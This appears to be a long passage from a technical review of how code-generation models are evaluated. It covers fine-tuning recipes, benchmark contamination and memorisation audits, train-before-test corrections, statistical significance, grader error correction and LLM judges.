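Since SWE-Llama, researchers have built much larger training sets modelled on SWE-bench. *SWE-Lego* (2026) combines real pull requests with artificial tasks and trains models to imitate stronger agents. Its 8-billion-parameter model scored 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and its 32-billion-parameter model scored 52.6%. In 2023, no model had resolved even 5% of the original benchmark without help finding the right files.

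Tables of such results still compare models under different conditions. *SWE-Dev* (2025) lists fine-tuned open models beside proprietary models used without fine-tuning, and reports that its own model scores 36.6%, 3.4 points above GPT-4o. The entries also use different scaffolds, the programs that let a model search files, edit them and run commands. *SWE-Master* (2026) copies each competitor's published score so that every model appears with the scaffold its developers intended. This compares complete systems fairly, but it can't show how much of a difference in scores comes from training.

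Several studies have tested whether this training carries over to other software engineering tasks. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) evaluates agents with 7 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified and on SWT-Bench, where an agent must write tests that reproduce a reported bug. Models trained on three different datasets improved by similar amounts on SWE-bench. On SWT-Bench, only one of the models trained with earlier methods resolved more tasks than before training, and only one other improved the coverage of its tests.

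The study's own model improved on both benchmarks and on a third, Commit-0, which involves building a library. But its training data covered all three kinds of task, with 213 examples of resolving issues, 183 of reproducing them and 28 of building libraries, as well as 280 general examples. These improvements therefore show that a model can learn the three kinds of task, but they are weak evidence that it would do well on a fourth.

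*Hybrid-Gym* (2026) likewise finds that training on issue solving does not transfer reliably to writing tests or building libraries. It instead trains agents on simpler exercises, such as finding the function that an issue concerns or tracing what a piece of code depends on. Adding these exercises to the training data from the 2025 study improved results by 2.4% on SWE-bench Verified and 4.9% on SWT-Bench Verified. The exercises are not versions of either benchmark's task, so the gains are better evidence of general skill.

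Even another version of the same task can differ substantially from the original. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) tests its training method on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, and on SWE-bench-Live, another set of real issues. It says the differences between such tasks may explain its results, and leaves finding training that generalises better to future work.

### How much depends on the training recipe

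Models described as "fine-tuned on APPS" may have learned very different amounts. Le and colleagues fine-tuned CodeT5 and reported a score of 2.00% on the APPS test split, but Van der Vleuten fine-tuned the same model and got 0.22%. This ninefold difference is larger than the gap between the fine-tuned GPT-Neo and the smallest GPT-2. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, scored 0.70% after fine-tuning in one study and 1.82% in another.

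Van der Vleuten lists several possible causes. He trained on one solution per problem, while Le and colleagues used all of them. He held back some of the training data to decide when to stop training, and removed the example tests from the prompts because they overlapped with the hidden tests. His learning rate and other settings may also have been worse.

Van der Vleuten suggests that drawing 10 samples per problem instead of 1,000 also lowered his estimate. But drawing more samples makes a pass@k estimate steadier without raising it on average. The difference in decoding methods is a better explanation. Le and colleagues obtained their 2.00% with beam search, while the 0.22% came from random sampling at a temperature of 0.8. One of van der Vleuten's other models scored 0.41% when it always chose the most likely token and 0.19% when it sampled. If decoding had a similar effect here, it would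 explain a factor of about two, and the training would account for the remaining factor of four.

Fine-tuning for too long can lower a model's score. When Le and colleagues continued ordinary fine-tuning beyond the usual ten passes over the data, CodeT5's score fell from 2.00% to 1.50%, even though its training error kept decreasing. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the model learned details of the training solutions that did not help with new problems. If two models are fine-tuned for the same number of passes, one could therefore be undertrained and the other overfitted.

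### The case for fine-tuned evaluation

A prompted model can fail because it misunderstood what the grader wanted, and a researcher may have to try many prompts to discover this. Fine-tuning every model on the same examples gives each a chance to learn the format and unstated conventions. It can also make results more regular. Austin and colleagues found that the differences between model sizes on MBPP were more uniform after fine-tuning, while few-shot results were noisy.

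Fine-tuning also shows how well a model can do with further training, which prompting can't. A company that uses its own programming language will care more about how well a model handles that language after training on the company's code than before. The special notation in MathQA is a small example. Few-shot scores were low and nearly the same for all three model sizes, but each model solved about 80% of the problems after training. The few-shot scores therefore greatly understated what the models could be trained to do.

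This argument depends on giving every model in the comparison the same opportunity, which is impossible when a developer doesn't let outsiders train its model. The size of the training split matters too. With MBPP's 374 examples, fine-tuning raised most models' scores by a similar amount and kept the differences between them. With MathQA's 19,209, the smallest model nearly caught up with the largest. Fine-tuning on a small split mainly tests what a model had already learned, but models can learn so much from a large split that the choice of model hardly matters.

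## Is a model called zero-shot really untrained on the task?

"Zero-shot" describes only what the person running a benchmark did, so the developer may already have trained the model on the task. The training data may contain the benchmark's own problems, which is called contamination, or thousands of similar problems, which *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) calls training on the test task.

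Suppose a developer collects code from GitHub, and one of the files contains `similar_elements`, the reference solution to the MBPP problem about two lists. The training data is then contaminated, and the model may reproduce the solution without working anything out. Now suppose the developer deletes every copy of MBPP but writes 50,000 new exercises like this one:

```python
# Write a function to find the values that occur in only one of two lists.
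# assert set(unshared_values([1, 2, 3], [2, 3, 4])) == set([1, 4])
def unshared_values(a, b):
    return list(set(a) ^ set(b))
```

A model trained on such exercises, none of which come from MBPP, still learns to take the function's name from the assertion and to keep the answer short. This would give it an advantage on MBPP over a model trained only on ordinary software.

Some cases fall between trained and untrained. Developers often use one model to write training data for another. If the first model has memorised benchmark problems, the exercises it writes may be close copies of them. Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on it, by building several versions and releasing the one that scores best.

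Training on the test task can have a large effect without any contamination. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked web documents by their similarity to examples from ten benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and trained models on the top 10% of the text. It also removed text that overlapped with the test questions. The resulting models needed slightly less than half the computation to match the accuracy of models trained on a strong general-purpose selection of text. Even the top-ranked documents only moderately resembled the benchmark examples. The ten benchmarks don't involve code, but a developer could choose programming text in the same way.

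### Looking for contamination in code

Researchers with the training data can search it for test problems, as Le and colleagues did for APPS and MBPP. Jain, Han and colleagues note in *LiveCodeBench* (2025) that Riddell and colleagues (2024) look for contamination using edit distance and syntax-tree similarity, which can reveal a copy even if its variables are renamed.

Outsiders don't have the training data for most leading models, so they must rely on indirect signs. One is a drop in scores on problems released after the training cutoff, the date when the model's training data ends. In 2023, *A Natural Experiment on LLM Data Contamination in Code Generation* tested GPT models for this drop on problems from Codeforces and from Project Euler, a site for mathematical programming puzzles. Pass rates varied with a problem's release date and its popularity on GitHub.

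Jain and colleagues built LiveCodeBench for such comparisons. They collected 612 problems that LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces had published between May 2023 and August 2024, recorded each problem's publication date, and tested 52 models. The score of the 33-billion-parameter base version of DeepSeek's code model fell most sharply, from about 60% on LeetCode problems published in May 2023 to almost zero on those published in September. GPT-4o's score on LeetCode problems also fell steeply around its official cutoff of November 2023.

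Two months of LeetCode supplied only about 40 problems, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points. That is too small to explain a fall from 60% to almost zero. The later problems might also have been harder, but then every model's score should have fallen at the same time. A second model can serve as a control. Suppose model A's cutoff falls between an early and a late period, and model B's falls before both or after both. The part of A's fall that points to contamination is then

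$$(A_{\text{early}} - A_{\text{late}}) - (B_{\text{early}} - B_{\text{late}}).$$

If model A's score falls from 60% to 35% while model B's falls from 62% to 57%, harder problems probably account for about 5 points of A's fall and contamination for about 20.

Smaller drops in score are harder to interpret without a control. Mistral's Codestral scored 36.5% on problems published before the end of January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones, a difference small enough that the later problems may simply have been harder. The steep drops occurred mainly on LeetCode problems, while scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly level. Perhaps LeetCode solutions were more common in the training data. If so, averaging scores over all the sites would partly hide the drop.

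Publicly available solutions don't always leave such signs. *Quantifying Memorization Advantage in Code LLMs* (2026) examined Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, and CVEFixes, a collection of fixes for security flaws. Researchers have often suspected that both leaked into training data, but the study found unexpectedly little sign of memorisation in any of its models. The models may have learned general patterns from this data instead of memorising it. A published solution is a good reason to check for contamination, but it doesn't prove that a score is inflated.

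### Recalling fixes from SWE-bench Verified

The projects in SWE-bench Verified are public, along with their fixes and release notes. In the same February 2026 audit that found overly strict tests, OpenAI checked whether models from three developers had memorised the tasks. It had GPT-5 question each model about every task. GPT-5 could see the description, the reference fix and the tests, and it had 15 turns to find a prompt that drew out details it had not given away. A judge model rated how much the answers revealed, and another checked the strongest cases for hints from GPT-5. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the strong cases by hand and published one for each model:

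| Model | Clues in the prompt | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The task's ID and part of its title, about avoiding a database query when the username is missing | The two lines that the fix adds, including a check for a missing password |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The task's ID and a summary of a change to Astropy, an astronomy library | The file, the function, and a comment and four lines of code that the fix deletes |
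| Gemini 3 Flash | The task's ID only | Details of the task description, and the fix, which changes the pattern for valid usernames |

Gemini's is the clearest of these examples because nothing in its prompt mentioned usernames. Claude quoted code that was in Astropy before the fix. This is good evidence that its training data included Astropy, but SWE-bench gives every model that code anyway.

OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact fix. The two lines are right, even though the clue hadn't mentioned the password. But GPT-5.2 put them too early in the function, before the step that looks for a username supplied under another field name. Its version would therefore reject some logins that the real fix accepts, which shows that a model can reproduce a memorized fix incorrectly.

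The audit concludes that all three models had trained on at least some of the problems and solutions. It doesn't give the share of tasks each model could recall or estimate how many points recall added to its score. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same procedure found far fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

Memory helps most when a test requires something the task description leaves out. OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. As with `get_annotation` in pylint, a correct solution that used another name would fail. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had an `edit_only` parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and then implemented it.

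Django's release notes described the change that the model was supposed to work out for itself, and they supplied a name that no programmer could have derived from the description. Knowing the release notes is useful in ordinary programming, but a programmer adding a feature to an unreleased version would have no notes describing it.

A model can outscore another that is equally good at programming if it remembers names that the tests require but the tasks don't state. Suppose 10 of 100 tasks have such strict tests, and two models each write correct solutions to 80% of the strict tasks and 80% of the rest. The model that remembers none of the names passes 72 tasks. The other remembers the name in half of the eight strict tasks it solves correctly, so it passes 76.

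### Practice that a date filter can't remove

A model can't have trained on a problem published after its cutoff, but it may have trained on thousands of older problems of the same kind. Jain and colleagues compared models' scores on HumanEval+ (HumanEval with extra tests) with their scores on easy LiveCodeBench problems published from September 2023 to May 2024. Most closed models and base models (which have had no later training to follow instructions) did about equally well on both. Many fine-tuned open models did well only on HumanEval+. A DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 60% on HumanEval+ and 26% on the LiveCodeBench problems. It ranked above the far larger Command R+ on HumanEval+ but well below it on LiveCodeBench.

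Jain and colleagues call this overfitting to HumanEval. It could come from leaked problems or from training on short functions with docstrings. The base versions of the open models did not show the same imbalance, so the later training probably caused it. That training also raised the LiveCodeBench scores of three large open models by between 7 and 10 points, but fine-tuned open models generally still did much better on HumanEval+ than on LiveCodeBench.

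LiveCodeBench scores can also reflect training on similar problems. Jain and colleagues note that the StarCoder models were trained on contest problems. Developers have since used large collections of such problems for reinforcement learning. Scores have risen a great deal, and Artificial Analysis' *LiveCodeBench Benchmark* lists 91.7% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Some of the rise may come from this training, but filtering by date can't show how much. Filtering also requires a steady supply of new problems, because a model trained in 2026 could have seen all 612 original problems.

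LiveCodeBench also accepts only Python. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) extends it to other languages, where training on Python solutions would probably help a model less.

### Old and new models after the same training

Researchers can measure the effect of training for a task by giving every model the same training for it and seeing which differences remain. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this with 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks that don't test code, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (word problems in school mathematics).

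They compared models trained before and after November 2023, because technical reports had started to describe relevant practices around that time. The developers of Qwen, for instance, had included instruction data in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. The developers of StableLM 2 had reworded some of their data to resemble question answering. Newer models also tend to use more computation, so the researchers fitted an equation that separates the two effects:

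$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

$A$ is the model's accuracy, and $C$ is its pretraining compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Compute does not improve accuracy when $\log C$ is below the threshold $c_e$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. If two models have the same compute, $\theta$ is the newer model's expected advantage in accuracy.

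The lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained all 56 models three times through the same task data, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. After this training, $\theta$ was small and not statistically significant on either benchmark. The older models, many of which had started at the level of guessing, improved much more than the newer ones.

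In this study, accuracy still rose closely with compute after training, so at least the differences due to compute remained. So much training might have erased real differences between the models, as it nearly did for Austin and colleagues' models on MathQA.

In a control experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the correction on a gap with a known cause. They used only older models and trained a copy of each on the task data for one pass. The trained copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had outscored the older ones. After both groups were trained further on the task, this gap disappeared too. The correction can therefore remove an advantage that comes from task training. The experiment doesn't show that the correction would preserve an advantage from another source, such as better general training data.

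Another experiment makes it less likely that contamination also favoured the newer models. On ARC and HellaSwag, two other question sets, the usual grading program calculates the probability the model assigns to the text of each possible answer and picks the most probable one. Newer models had no significant advantage under this method. When the researchers instead listed the options in the prompt and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does, newer models had a large lead on the same questions and answers. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats. The newer models' lead on MMLU disappeared when the researchers graded it by the probability of each answer's text, so these models had become better at multiple-choice tests without knowing more of the answers.

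The correction also moved the 56 models an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K rankings and 4.8 in the MMLU rankings. One model moved 21 places on GSM8K. The researchers found similar effects in 36 instruction-following and chat models. The difference between results on HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench fits the same pattern, but Jain and colleagues did not give their models equal training, so we can't tell from their results how large the effect is for code.

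### Training every model before the test

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose the same correction as a general remedy. Before comparing models, the evaluator would train them all on the same task data, using enough to make up for differences in their earlier training on the task. The data can come from outside the benchmark. For example, training on MMLU-style questions also removed the newer models' lead on the reformatted ARC and HellaSwag.

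Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, again with no code among them. They ranked the models on each benchmark and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

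Average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 without the training to 0.76 with it. If there are no ties, two benchmarks on average ranked 76% of pairs of models the same way without the training and 88% with it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Fine-tuning could have produced this agreement by making all models behave alike. To test this, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each base model predicted ordinary text from 2025 before they fine-tuned it. Rankings by this measure agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. The rankings after fine-tuning therefore seem to reflect something already present in the base models. For models already trained to follow instructions, the average tau was only 0.51.

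The choice of benchmarks may make the method look somewhat more reliable than it is. Zhang and colleagues excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Only two of the final 24 require the model to generate an answer, and the rest are scored by comparing the probabilities it assigns to fixed options. Writing a program is less like choosing among fixed options than most of the tasks they tested are.

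The correction also takes a lot of compute. Covering 61 models and 24 benchmarks required 1,464 fine-tuned models, and the researchers tried three learning rates for each, for a total of 4,392 training runs. They reply that evaluators would need fewer benchmarks if the corrected rankings agree so well.

For code, a shortage of training data may be a greater obstacle. The study used only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, which would rule out HumanEval and MBPP. Evaluators would have to get training examples from other sources. Some companies also make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. Zhang and colleagues hope the method will give companies a reason to allow it, but until then, some of the strongest models can't be evaluated this way.

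Giving every model the same training before the test could change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a 2026 paper, models benchmarks as a game between developers and looks for a Nash equilibrium, where no developer can gain by changing strategy alone. It proves that current benchmarks create games with no such equilibrium, and that under mild conditions, training every model before the test creates exactly one, in which the ranking follows the models' underlying quality. Intuitively, a developer gains little from training a model for the test privately if every competitor's model will get the same training anyway.

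### Reinforcement learning on the test questions

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that the choice of training data can affect the corrected scores. They fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Their own method needs no training split and uses reinforcement learning in two stages:

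1. The model practises on a single problem with a known answer, which teaches it the form of the task.
2. The model answers each of the benchmark's own questions 32 times. The training program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that gave it. It never uses the real answers.

If 20 of the 32 attempts give the answer 18, for example, those 20 earn a reward, whether or not 18 is right. This makes a model that is usually right more consistent, but it may make a model that is poor at the task consistently wrong. On a set of clinical cases, a model that skipped the first stage ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses.

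With both stages, the rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Pairs of benchmarks that already agreed still did. Using a different single practice problem changed MATH500 scores by less than one point.

The method also narrowed the gap between base models and versions that other researchers had trained to reason. A 3-billion-parameter base model built on Llama 3.2 scored 0.6% on MATH500, and a version trained by reinforcement learning scored 50.0%. After Wang and Heckel's method was applied, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%. The first two scores come from earlier papers, whose prompts and length limits may have been different, so some of the change could have other causes. Models that had learned from the outputs of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent lead, so practice doesn't explain every gap.

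Wang and Heckel's method trains on test questions, which would normally count as contamination, but it does so without the answers and in the same way for every model. They checked for overfitting by training on half of MATH500 and testing on both halves, which gave nearly the same scores. On GSM8K with a small model, the method took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary evaluation, compared with 32 times for supervised fine-tuning.

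They say the method is not well suited to generating code, because agreement between programs is an unreliable sign of correctness. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so the vote would have to compare their outputs, and the samples could all share a bug. This happened with Austin and colleagues' largest model on the problem about removing the first and last occurrences of a letter, so a majority vote would have rewarded the mistake. Rewarding programs for passing the benchmark's own tests would avoid the vote, but it would train the models on the answers.

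### Is practice on the task legitimate?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Such training prepared runners better, and the organisers let everyone do it rather than banning it. Likewise, a developer who wants a model to write good Python has every reason to train it on Python exercises. Someone who needs a Python function benefits from the model's skill, however the model acquired it.

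This is a good argument when the benchmark's task is also the user's task. Practice on word problems can teach reasoning that people want, while practice at picking from a list of options is of little use outside exams. The small DeepSeek model's 60% on HumanEval+ is relevant to someone who wants short, self-contained functions, but it would mislead someone with less familiar problems, even easy ones.

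Training on data selected for a broad set of tasks seems to carry over better than training on data selected for a narrow one. In the study that matched web documents to benchmarks, models trained on documents matched to the ten standard benchmarks did best on those benchmarks but lost some broader ability. Models trained on documents matched to 39 other benchmarks remained competitive on the ten, although the researchers had not selected any data for those ten.

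Practice on the task causes more trouble when researchers use the score to judge something else, such as whether a new way of building models is better. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much newer models improved the best accuracy available for a given amount of pretraining compute. After correcting for practice, they found an improvement only a sixth as large. Users may still benefit in ways this comparison leaves out. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters closely matched Llama 2 with 70 billion after similar pretraining compute, and the smaller model is much cheaper to run.

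Zhang and colleagues recommend using both kinds of score. The uncorrected score, which includes whatever the model gained from practice, is more relevant to someone who will use the model as it is. The corrected score is more relevant to someone who plans to train the model further, because another model's head start on the task may disappear after that training.

### What developers disclose

To interpret a zero-shot score, a reader needs to know what the model was trained on. Some developers publish this, including those of Nemotron-Cascade and SWE-Lego, so readers can see that these models were trained on contest problems and bug fixes before being tested on the same kinds of task. But as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues noted in 2024, the pretraining data of most recent models is not public. Even a report that describes the data may leave out how the developers chose it. The developers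 of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures by testing how different ones affected benchmark scores, which can unintentionally favour material that resembles the benchmarks.

In February 2026, OpenAI responded to its findings by no longer reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asking other developers to stop too. It also advised benchmark makers to password-protect published datasets, and developers to filter out files containing canary strings, unique markers that identify test data. These measures help keep test problems out of training data, but a developer who follows them could train a model on a million similar tasks and still correctly call its score zero-shot.

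## How can two code models be compared fairly?

An evaluator can run both models on a benchmark such as MBPP or APPS before and after the same fine-tuning, and grade every answer twice, once by running test cases and once by comparing it with the reference solutions. This separates the effect of training from the effect of grading.

### Changing the training and the grading separately

The results in this table are invented.

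| Model | Training | Passes the tests | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Before fine-tuning | 80% | 30% |
| A | After fine-tuning | 82% | 62% |
| B | Before fine-tuning | 60% | 27% |
| B | After fine-tuning | 70% | 56% |

A leads B in every comparison where both models are trained and graded the same way. But a study that prompted A, fine-tuned B and graded both by exact match would find B ahead by 26 points.

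Comparing a model's pass rates before and after fine-tuning isolates the effect of training. B gained 10 points and A only 2, so B had more to learn from the training split, but its pass rate remained below A's. Comparing the exact-match score and pass rate for the same answers isolates the effect of grading. Before fine-tuning, A's exact-match score is 50 points below its pass rate because most of its correct answers differ in form from the references.

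Training and grading also interact. Fine-tuning raised B's exact match by 29 points but its pass rate by only 10, and the difference of 19 points is the interaction:

$$I = (M_{\text{after}} - M_{\text{before}}) - (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}),$$

where $M$ is the exact-match score and $T$ the pass rate. For A it is 30 points. If the tests are sound, interactions this large mean that both models mainly learned to write in the form of the references.

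Because of the interaction, how much of the misleading result is due to training and how much to grading depends on which is changed first. A's lead falls by 46 points, from +20 (both models prompted, graded by tests) to −26. Changing the grading first lowers the lead by 17 points, and fine-tuning B then lowers it by another 29. In the opposite order, fine-tuning B accounts for 10 points and the grading for 36. A study that reports all eight numbers avoids this problem.

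The same training settings may not suit both models, so the evaluator should choose each model's learning rate and number of passes over the training data using separate validation problems.

### How much of a difference is chance?

A benchmark contains only some of the problems its makers could have written, and another selection would have given a different score. For a score $s$ on $n$ problems, the standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is

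$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

At a score of 50%, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points on HumanEval's 164 problems and 2.2 points on a benchmark with 500. A margin of two standard errors either way covers the true score about 95% of the time, so a model that scores 50% on HumanEval could have a true score anywhere from 42% to 58%.

Two models are usually tested on the same problems, and they tend to succeed or fail on many of the same ones. Comparing their results problem by problem removes this shared variation, which makes the estimated difference between their scores more precise. If two models with scores near 50% were instead tested on different sets of 164 problems, the standard error of the difference would be 5.5 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the gain in precision from problem-by-problem comparison "free" and recommends the method wherever it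 is practicable.

Suppose A solves 90 of the 164 problems and B solves 80:

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A solves** | 78 | 12 |
| **A fails** | 2 | 72 |

The 150 problems on which the models agree don't help determine which is better. If the models were equally good, each of the other 14 would be as likely to favour one as the other. Under that assumption, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 is 1.3%, by McNemar's exact test. Pairing the problems reduces the standard error of the 6.1-point difference from 5.5 points to 2.2. Pairing would not have helped if the models had disagreed on 90 problems, split 50 to 40, because their results would then have been almost uncorrelated.

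*VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of 1,006 contest problems, applies this test to current models. It finds no significant difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at writing proofs about programs, and warns that this doesn't mean the models are equally good. Its margins of error don't include the variation from running the same model again. An evaluator can reduce that variation by averaging several answers to each problem.

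### Correcting for the grader's errors

More problems make a score steadier, but they don't remove a bias in the grader. An evaluator who knows the false-pass rate $f$ and the share $r$ of correct programs that the tests reject can correct for it. Solving the earlier formula for the observed score gives $a$, the share of programs that are correct:

$$a = \frac{\text{score} - f}{1 - f - r}.$$

With $f$ = 5% and $r$ = 15%, an observed score of 61% implies that (0.61 − 0.05)/0.80 = 70% of the programs are correct. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, and the algebra is the same for test cases.

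To estimate $f$ and $r$, someone has to establish by other means which programs are right, for example by reading them carefully. This adds uncertainty. If the evaluator checks $m_w$ wrong programs and $m_c$ correct ones, the standard error of the corrected score is approximately

$$\frac{1}{1-f-r}\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n} + (1-a)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_w} + a^2\,\frac{r(1-r)}{m_c}}.$$

With 500 problems and 100 checked programs of each kind, the 70% estimate has a standard error of 4.2 points, so the true value could be from about 62% to 78%. If the evaluator knew $f$ and $r$ exactly, the standard error would be 2.7 points. Because most of this model's programs are correct, most of the added uncertainty comes from $r$, and checking more correct programs would reduce it most. Lee and colleagues suggest checking about ten programs of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide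 the remaining checks.

The evaluator needs separate error rates for each model. Suppose a second model also scores 61%, but the tests pass 20% of its wrong programs and reject 5% of its correct ones. Its true rate is (0.61 − 0.20)/0.75, or about 55%, which is 15 points below the first model's. Someone who applied the first model's error rates to both would wrongly conclude that the models are tied. The difference in $f$ was even larger between SantaCoder and GPT-4 on HumanEval's original tests.

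Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that assuming a grader has the same error rates for both models can give badly misleading results. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions from a general knowledge benchmark, with a third model as the grader. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the raw grades showed it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the grades with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points. With separate error rates for each model, the estimated difference was close to zero, but its margin of error ran from −64 to +53 points.

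The grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The value of $1-f-r$ was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen, and dividing by 0.09 multiplied small errors by about eleven. Fiedler advises researchers to report $1-f-r$ for each model and to weaken their claims when it is low or differs between models.

Another method, PPI++, works better when the automatic grader is poor. It starts from a model's accuracy on a sample of answers that people have checked, then adjusts this figure if the grader scores the full set higher or lower than the sample. The worse the grader, the smaller the adjustment, so in the worst case the estimate uses only the human checks. PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, three times the true gap.

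### Making reference solutions executable

A benchmark without tests supports only half of the design, but researchers can write the tests. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) did this in *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation* for 945 Stack Overflow problems from CoNaLa and its counterpart in Spanish, Japanese and Russian. The resulting benchmark, ODEX, has 1,707 tests and covers 79 Python libraries.

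Four students wrapped each snippet in a function, so that any variables it used but didn't define became arguments, and listed the libraries it needed. They then wrote tests and confirmed that the reference solution passed them. If a snippet sends a request to a website, the test simulates the reply. If it picks random whole numbers from 3 to 5, the test checks only that the results are in that range. Ling and colleagues had given randomness as a reason for not running the Hearthstone cards, but a check like this would work for at least some of them.

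Codex answers that passed the tests had almost the same BLEU scores as answers that failed, so BLEU was a poor measure of whether the code worked.

ODEX has only 1.8 tests per problem on average. Wang and colleagues argue that one test is enough for most problems, because grading with a single randomly chosen test gave nearly the same pass rates as grading with all of them. This is weak evidence, because the two methods are identical for any problem with only one test, and neither can reveal mistakes that all the tests miss. A language model could write more tests, but it should do so before seeing any answers. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) found in *On the risk of coding before testing* that tests written before the code caught 25% of faulty programs, compared with about 14% for tests written after it.

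Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Execution-based Evaluation for Data Science Code Generation Models*, found a way to check code by running it, without writing tests. Their benchmark, ExeDS, has 534 problems from data science notebooks, documents that mix code with its output. They recovered the notebooks' data files from GitHub, ran the code again and recorded what each reference solution printed. A model's program counts as correct if its output matches that record after the grader rounds numbers to two decimal places and removes explanatory text. The table shows four of the models they tested.

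| Model (2022) | Training | BLEU | Exact match | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuPyT5 | Fine-tuned | 35.3 | 6.2% | 31.6% |
| Codex | Zero-shot | 3.9 | 0.0% | 27.7% |
| PyMT5 | Fine-tuned | 25.7 | 2.8% | 19.7% |
| CodeGPT | Fine-tuned | 26.4 | 1.5% | 12.7% |

Codex is far behind the other three on BLEU but ranks second when the grader runs the code. JuPyT5 solves 21 more problems than Codex, a difference of only 1.4 standard errors if the two results are independent. A paired comparison might show which model is better, but it would need the results for each problem.

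Every column is based on the same answers, so differences between columns come only from grading. The results can't isolate the effect of training, because Huang and colleagues had no access to Codex's weights and didn't report the other models' scores before fine-tuning.

Comparing printed output also partly rewards models for printing in the expected format. Huang and colleagues read 50 JuPyT5 answers with the wrong output. In 8% the code did the right thing but never printed the result, and 24% printed too much. In one case, the task was to show how many rows and columns a table had. JuPyT5 printed a full summary of the table that included both numbers, and the grader marked it wrong. Fine-tuning on notebooks could therefore raise a model's score by teaching it what notebook authors usually print, without improving its calculations. Each program also runs on only one set of data, which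 amounts to a single test case.

### Language models as judges

When running the code is impractical, a language model can judge whether a program is correct by reading the task and the code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' verdicts with test results. The study used CoderEval, a benchmark of Java and Python functions from real projects, but first removed 86 of its 460 problems because the reference solution failed its own tests (59 problems) or a function that did nothing useful passed them (27 problems). The models then judged 2,686 functions written by people or by the same eight models.

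The best judge was GPT-4-turbo, already an old model by 2025. The table includes Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| GPT-4-turbo compared with the tests | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs it accepted ($f$) | 50% | 35% |
| Correct programs it rejected ($r$) | 28% | 54% |
| $1-f-r$ | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.21 | 0.10 |

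With the Java error rates, the judge would give a score of 65% to a model that is right 70% of the time and 59% to one that is right 40% of the time, reducing a 30-point gap to less than 7 points.

Crupi and colleagues read 15 false approvals and 15 false rejections from each judge. In 37% of the false approvals, the judge had missed a bug, such as a missing check that the description explicitly asked for. In 32%, it lacked information about other code in the project that a correct solution had to use, and in 27% the description was ambiguous. The most common cause of false rejections, at 33%, was hallucination, where the judge criticised statements that weren't in the program or reported existing features as missing. Another 19% came from misreading the code. Some judges also rejected correct programs for being inefficient, and in a few cases the judge was right and the tests were wrong.

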